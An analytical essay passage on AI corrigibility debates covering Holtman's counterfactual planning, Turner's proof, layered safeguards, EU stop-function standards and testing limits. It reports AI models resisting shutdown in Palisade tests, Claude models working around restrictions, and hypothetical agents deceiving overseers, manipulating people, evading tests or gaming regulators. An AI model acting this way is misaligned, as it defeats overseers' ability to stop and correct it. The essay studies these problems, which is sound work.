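The false part of the agent's model is a diagram drawn by its designers, not something the agent learns. More training improves L, and so makes Mi more accurate about everything except the button. But Yudkowsky's argument still applies where the planning itself is learned, as in the large neural networks behind today's AI agents, which have no separate planner that could be given Mi. Holtman says that one could in theory train a system to imitate a counterfactual planner, though the training times might be completely impractical. A network that had only learned to imitate the planner would also be the kind of system Yudkowsky was worried about. Holtman prefers to adapt each architecture by hand, which he expects to be very straightforward for the stop button.

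### Turner's proof

Alex Turner found no formal analysis of the claim that corrigibility conflicts with coherence, so he wrote one. He used the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Under this theorem, an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

Turner's agent moves between three places, A, B and C. It starts at B, and its reward depends on where it is after ten steps. At the start it can disable correction and then go to any of the three. If it doesn't, people replace its plan with one that leads to A.

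If the reward depends only on the place, the agent can never strictly prefer being corrected. When people want to send it to A, it can disable correction and still walk to A for the same reward. It can be indifferent to correction if no place is better than A. But people may want to send it to B or C instead, and to be indifferent whichever place they choose, it must value all three equally, which leaves it with no goal.

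Turner then let the reward also depend on whether people had corrected the agent. The reward can then rank every corrected outcome above every uncorrected one, so the agent accepts correction. But in a world where people would leave it alone unless it manipulated them into correcting it, the same agent manipulates them. No fixed ranking of final outcomes gives the right behaviour in both worlds, which is what Turner means by calling this form of corrigibility incoherent.

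Holtman replied that the proof works only if an outcome is a final state. A reward function that depends on the whole history, including the agent's actions, can penalize disabling correction whatever the final state. Turner had considered such a penalty and called it a hacky prohibition. Holtman thought the proof showed that prohibitions like this may be necessary, because corrigibility is a preference about an agent's methods rather than the final state it reaches. He also thought the four axioms were much weaker than Yudkowsky's idea of coherence, which seems to include a drive for self-preservation.

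Holtman is right about the logic, since a ranking of histories can distinguish cases that a ranking of final states can't. But somebody still has to write the prohibitions, and the 2015 paper warned that an agent penalised for manipulation will look for kinds of manipulation that the definition misses.

Turner also asked how counterfactual planning would handle his network. Holtman said the network would first need redrawing to separate the agent's position from the policy loaded into its computer. In the redrawn network, the planner expects to reach its favourite place whether or not people correct it, so it has no reason to disable correction. It also has no reason to leave correction enabled, because only the last step counts and ten steps are enough to disable correction and still get there. Designers would have to add a penalty for disabling correction, as they must with the 2019 safety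 layer.

### Would learning undo the edit?

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* applies the idea to more than stop buttons. Holtman compares it to children pretending that the floor is lava, and to a business owner who knows that one sex is more profitable to serve but treats all customers alike. His diagram shows a reinforcement learner with two world models. The machine learns the first from observation. An editing step then creates the second by making the first wrong in some chosen respect, and the machine uses this second model to make decisions.

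When Holtman announced the paper on a forum in December 2021, a commenter objected that the learned model would compensate for the distortion. For instance, if the edit subtracts ten from every estimate of a customer's value, a learner rewarded for profit might start setting its estimates ten too high, which would make the edited model accurate again.

Holtman granted that this could conceivably happen if designers took no care, and he identified two requirements. First, distorting the estimate in advance must be able to cancel the edit, which is possible if the edit subtracts ten but not if it overwrites the estimate with a fixed value. Second, a feedback loop must be strong enough to produce exactly the right distortion while the learning algorithm pushes the model to agree with past observations. A learner that fits its world model to observations alone, and plans separately, has no such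 loop. Holtman found the problem harder to rule out in model-free systems, which learn what to do without building a full world model, and he gave no assurance against a deliberate attacker.

The commenter accepted this, provided the learning step sensibly erases the effect of the edit, but still doubted that anyone could make the edit cleanly. Networks often spread a piece of knowledge across many parts, so only testing the system could show that an edit had worked. The paper concedes much of this. Holtman says that finding software that can reliably make a deep network represent a wooden floor as lava is an open research problem, and suggests wrapping the network in a causal diagram instead. That works for the stop button because designers know where the agent's computer ends and the world begins. The stop button is one of the easier cases, since an attribute such as a customer's sex has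 no such boundary.

### Does difficult work need a goal-directed AI?

In a later exchange, a commenter named Simon suspected that Holtman's solutions would yield only agents too weak to do anything impressively new. He argued that work beyond human level requires an AI that searches for a way to reach a target. For example, he thought a giant language model trained on all human knowledge could not solve quantum gravity from a single prompt. He thought it might if it could query itself repeatedly or learn from its own feedback, but he counted that as goal-directed search. Today's reasoning models do something similar.

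Holtman mostly agreed that such work needs some form of search. His planner searches and judges actions by their consequences, but in Mi instead of the real world. So Simon's point doesn't count against this design, which can search as hard as any other planner. But a better search makes the indirect incentives more serious, because it is more likely to find the plan that begins by deceiving the overseers.

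Simon also asked how much extra engineering corrigibility would take. Holtman said that corrigibility in the narrow 2015 sense takes little or none for current systems. He guessed that the amount would stay low for AGI, partly because he expects AGI to learn its world model much as current systems do, by fitting a function to data.

Holtman's optimism depends on a forecast that AGI will have a planner that designers can separate from what the machine has learned. He has criticized other people's forecasts, writing that many items on Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster are speculative claims about "a technology nobody has seen yet". He admitted that his own contrary views are also informed gut feelings, though he ranks their credibility far above Yudkowsky's. His criticism applies to his own optimism but not to his central result, since anyone can check from the diagram that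 a planner using Mi has no direct reason to disable its button. Holtman allowed that a superior kind of machine learning might be incompatible with every known corrigibility technique, and gave this a fairly low probability. Agents that learn to plan inside a single network have since succeeded, which is a reason to raise that probability.

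## Layered safeguards, public demands and technical standards

Alex Turner asked how anyone could trust a black-box model to recognise its own stop signal. Holtman answered that engineers can test a system in the conditions it will work under and then make sure those conditions don't change. His example was an AGI that runs a paperclip factory. Its engineers have to keep the AGI inside the factory and keep out intruders and radically new technologies, either of which could put it in a situation nobody has tested.

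To keep the AGI in, Holtman listed four kinds of safeguard and suggested using them all:

- physical barriers that the agent can't breach with the resources it has
- human overseers who have a kill switch and aren't afraid to use it
- agent design, such as penalties in the reward function or planning with a deliberately wrong world model, which makes the agent less likely to want to leave
- automatic interlocks, like the switch that stops a machine when somebody opens its guard

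Holtman expected each safeguard to fail sometimes. In his experience, engineers make physical systems safe by layering such imperfect safeguards, and the work is often expensive, annoying to some of the people involved and philosophically unsatisfying.

Turner objected that we might not survive testing an AGI, even under its intended conditions, and that keeping those conditions fixed sounded like pausing the world forever. The factory example is a fair answer to the second objection, because the engineers only have to keep conditions steady in one building. It helps much less with an AI that does research or deals with the public, because such an AI is meant to handle new situations.

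Holtman's answer on survival was weaker. He called it almost a tautology that we might not survive AGI, and said he was interested in techniques that improve the odds. But engineers learn how often an interlock fails by watching interlocks fail, and they can't do that if we might not survive the first failure. They can test less capable systems, or one safeguard at a time, but then they need a reason to think the results also apply to AGI with all its safeguards in place.

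### How much do extra layers help?

Layering safeguards can make total failure very rare, but the main danger in relying on layers is that a single cause can disable them all. Suppose a factory has three safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a power cut. That cause alone defeats the whole system about once in 2,000 times (0.05 × 1/100), which is 500 times as often. A fourth safeguard on the same power supply would barely change that figure. Reducing the proportion of failures with a shared cause from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would improve it to about once in 10,000 times.

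IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the engineering field that deals with protective equipment. It includes a method for estimating what share of all failures are common cause failures, in which a single cause disables several safeguards. Designers score their system against a checklist, and the estimate is lower if, for example, they separate the safeguards physically or build them from different technologies.

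IEC 61508 also treats design mistakes differently from worn-out parts. A relay has a measurable failure rate, but a software bug is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. For software, the standard therefore prescribes stricter development and testing methods as the stakes rise, rather than relying on a failure rate. An unwanted motive in an AI is much more like a software bug than a worn-out relay.

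A capable agent could itself be the shared cause of the safeguards failing. Unlike a power cut, which disables safeguards by accident, an agent that wanted to leave the factory would search for a plan that gets past all of them. Holtman's list is vulnerable to this because one of its layers, the agent's design, is supposed to stop the agent from wanting to leave. If that layer fails, the other three have to contain an agent that is trying to get past them.

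Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four layers fails once in 100 times against ordinary accidents. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million times. But if the agent's design fails and the agent wants to leave, it may be able to beat each of the other three layers half the time. All four would then fail together once in 800 times (1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). The barriers, overseers and interlocks are still worth having, because they cut the risk to an eighth of what it would be without them. Most of the protection, though, comes from the agent's design, which is the focus of both Holtman's technical papers and MIRI's.

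### What the public could demand

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* is about who should demand safeguards and which ones they can reasonably ask for. Holtman starts by observing that companies already contain parts that restrain their pursuit of profit. For instance, a legal compliance officer blocks an illegal proposal however much money it would make.

An AI can have the same part. In Holtman's example, one program lists every advertisement the AI could show a visitor, and a second deletes the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements aimed at minors. A third estimates the profit from each remaining one, and the AI shows the most profitable. The second program could be an expert system, a technology from the 1980s in which programmers write the rules by hand.

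According to Holtman, companies routinely deploy designs like this, but outsiders may never hear about them. A machine-learning researcher who is asked for a law-abiding AI will probably propose a project to translate the law into rules automatically, and the public then has to wait for the research. Holtman wants the public to demand the old technology instead. His case is convincing for advertisements, which a program can check one by one, but less so for an agent that writes software or negotiates by email, whose actions may each look legal but cause harm in combination.

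His other main example is a company that sets an AI to maximise profit in its dealings with customers. A regulator fines the company when mistreated customers complain. The AI treats these fines as an ordinary business cost, so if it has an accurate world model, it will learn which customers complain and give expensive services only to them.

To see what the possible remedies would do, suppose that providing a service costs the company €20 and the fine for withholding it is €1,000. These numbers are also invented.

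| What the AI maximises | Customer with a 5% chance of complaining | 1% chance | 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, including fines | Provides the service (expected fine €50) | Withholds it (€10) | Withholds it (€0.10) |
| Profit, ignoring fines | Withholds it | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| Profit, with fines counted 100 times over | Provides it (€5,000) | Provides it (€1,000) | Withholds it (€10) |
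| Profit, minus a €30 penalty for each service withheld | Provides it | Provides it | Provides it |

Holtman suggests that a regulator could require the AI to plan with a world model that leaves the regulator out, or to use a reward function that ignores fines. Either would stop the AI from favouring people who complain. In this example, however, the AI would then treat everyone equally badly, so the requirement must be combined with another safeguard, such as the automated compliance officer. Multiplying the fines works better, but Holtman notes that it still fails customers who seldom complain. He considers it safer for designers to penalise the mistreatment directly, which requires somebody to define mistreatment.

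Holtman warned that if every company had such an AI, competition would push them all to game their customers and regulators, which could destabilise society. In 2021 he thought that building this kind of AI would take at least one more major technical breakthrough.

Holtman applies the engineer's standard to gaming. Markets and societies can tolerate a certain amount of it, so he doesn't ask for its mathematically perfect removal. He also complains that alignment researchers often note that fallible humans can't write a fully correct reward function, but seldom try to write the best one they can.

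Whether that attitude carries over to corrigibility depends on how much failure people can tolerate. A market survives a few cheated customers, and the regulator learns from each case, but the pessimists fear a failure that nobody gets to learn from. Holtman has said he sees a continuum between today's fairness problems and the long-term problems of AGI, where others on the forum see a gap. The same techniques may well apply along that whole continuum, but the acceptable failure rate surely falls as the stakes rise.

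### Whose problem is it?

Holtman traces part of the trouble to how software projects divide their work. A specification team talks to the people a system will affect and writes down what the system should do. An implementation team then builds it. The specification team has to deal with conflicting interests, and many technologists choose careers that let them avoid this. Machine-learning research suits them because researchers take the reward function as given and study only how well a system maximises it.

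In Holtman's experience, most technical experts ignore or deflect gentle pressure to join the specification team. He thinks pushing harder would be unkind and unlikely to work. He would rather classify many alignment problems as problems of politics and systems engineering. Systems engineering covers the whole path from specification to implementation, including a system's effects on society. When he announced the paper, he compared the usual approach to treating the steam engine's impact on society as a problem for steam-engine engineers.

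This account fits the advertising and customer-service examples well, where the technology exists and people disagree about what to require of it. The stop button is a harder case because almost everyone agrees on what it should do, but MIRI complains that nobody knows how to implement one in a very capable agent, and a regulator can't fix that by demanding one.

### From demands to standards

Holtman later worked on the kind of document that turns a public demand into a specification. In December 2023 Holtman advertised for a research analyst at the AI Standards Lab, which prepares material for people who write AI standards. The lab's catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), lists Holtman Systems Research among its affiliations. It describes ways general-purpose AI can cause harm and measures against them, and is not tied to any one country's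 law. The contributors avoided text under other people's copyright, which makes the wording easier for standards writers to reuse.

The European Union offers the clearest test of whether such work leads to an enforceable stop function. Article 14 of its AI Act already requires that, where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment and as safety components of regulated products. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard gains what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls a presumption of conformity, which means the burden is on the authorities to prove that the product breaks the law.

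These standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, gained official status in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management at companies that supply AI systems, so no harmonised standard yet specifies how a stop function should work.

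A clause requiring a stop function would most likely appear in a draft on human oversight, listed in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and open for public comment from August to October 2026. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the oversight of AI systems in any sector. A stop function could fall within that scope, but the listing's scope doesn't mention one. Even a strict clause might only test whether the system halts when somebody presses the button, and not whether a system that foresees the press will try to prevent it, which is the question Holtman and MIRI disagree about.

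Standards for general-purpose models, the kind that worry MIRI most, are further behind. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for them. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

Part of the difficulty is technical. Galisai (2026), a researcher at Sapienza University of Rome, lists several reasons AI is hard to standardise, including random variation in its behaviour and immature evaluation methods. He proposes that general standards set out the process and the evidence a company must produce, and leave acceptable thresholds to each industry. That is close to how functional safety works, but the work of connecting functional safety with AI is unfinished. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed ISO/IEC TS 22440, the international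 specification on functional safety and AI, as under development.

Holtman wanted these decisions to come from a debate among everyone they affect. The EU's process falls short of that because experts join the drafting committee through national standards bodies. In November 2026, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for a more open process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

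### Will testing find the faults that matter?

A standard can only require tests that somebody knows how to run. The forum post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, by a writer named Jeremy, is the best recent argument that such tests will miss the main problem. Jeremy criticizes the hope, expressed by both Paul Christiano and Max Harms, that an almost corrigible AI will help its makers correct it, so that repeated testing and repair gradually make it fully corrigible.

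Jeremy compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can only test it on a lake. The tests will soon reveal leaks and poor handling, but the ship must also survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which you can't reproduce on a lake. Shipbuilders solve this by calculating the greatest stress that waves could cause, testing each part against it, and allowing for rust, collisions and human error. They succeed because they understand how the ocean differs from the lake.

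For an AI, the lake is a laboratory where the system has little control and has learned little since its training. The storm is the period after it has run several large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about what it wants. Jeremy's examples of what might change come from human psychology. A person may have a desire that shows only once it becomes achievable, or good habits, learned for a parent's approval, that collapse when the person reflects on them. An AI with a similar flaw could pass every test in the laboratory.

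Repairs are also less reliable for models than for ships, where engineers can find the hole that causes a leak. Developers can train a misbehaving model on examples until the behaviour stops, but they may only have taught it to pass the test, and then they have lost the evidence that anything was wrong. Jeremy concludes that testing and repair will deal with the visible problems and then stop producing progress.

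This argument is awkward for Holtman because Jeremy accepts the engineering standard. A bridge builder's safety factor of 3 works because somebody has calculated the force it multiplies. Jeremy claims that nobody can do that calculation for AGI.

One commenter replied that safety engineers extend their tests gradually. They would take the ship to sea for half an hour on a calm day, then return and study the readings. Jeremy answered that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe conditions takes more theoretical understanding than the field has. Gradual testing is also harder with a capable AI because, unlike a ship, it may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

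Another commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle ground where the AI notices its own goals starting to shift and warns people. Religious believers, for instance, often lose their faith in stages. Jeremy agreed that this sometimes happens and that people could sometimes catch it, but thought many changes would be too quick or too messy.

The post argues convincingly that passing tests won't prove an AI corrigible, but it gives weaker support for its further conclusion that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". Jeremy reached that conclusion by imagining flaws that would survive testing and judging how likely each was. He acknowledges that this exercise can overestimate the risk by rewarding far-fetched ideas. He also agrees that each repair improves the odds a little, but expects the benefit to level off quickly.

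His proposal is surprisingly close to Holtman's. He wants developers to abandon large language models for designs with separate, visible beliefs and goals. Holtman's counterfactual planner separates its world model from its reward function, and the 2021 paper recommends older AI techniques partly because they make worst-case analysis easier. Both men would find the current approach to AI hard to make safe, though Holtman is far more hopeful about the alternatives.

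Other participants in these debates expect ordinary engineering to be enough. One commenter argued that nobody needs a mathematically elegant account of corrigibility, only systems that do useful work without stopping people from changing their goals, and that developers can train for this as they do for any other property. The commenter cited KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than most people and does nothing to avoid being switched off. Somebody replied, correctly, that KataGo has no concept of being switched off. The example therefore shows that skill alone doesn't make a system resist shutdown, but it doesn't address the problem that Soares and colleagues described, which arises only once a system can represent its own off switch.

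### How today's systems respond

Language models are a better test because they can represent an off switch. Holtman's remark that nearly all AI systems let people switch them off was hard to dispute in 2021, but in Palisade Research's 2025 shutdown tests, some models interfered with shutdown to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Even if Neel Nanda is right to blame conflicting instructions for most of this behaviour, it isn't harmless, because real instructions often conflict.

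In October 2026, Anthropic published evidence from outside such tests in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

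The incidents are relevant to the paperclip factory, although these models weren't resisting shutdown and Anthropic could still cut off their access. A restriction on what a model may do is one of Holtman's barriers, and the models got past it during ordinary tasks. MIRI's informal argument about obstacles predicts this. Anthropic noticed the failure and put a stronger barrier in place, as Holtman would recommend.

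People can still switch these systems off, as Holtman said, but they can no longer assume that a system which knows about its off switch will not interfere with it. A safety engineer would want to know how often such interference occurs, and under what conditions. Palisade's results suggest that rates measured in the laboratory will be hard to apply in the field, because a change of wording is enough to alter them.
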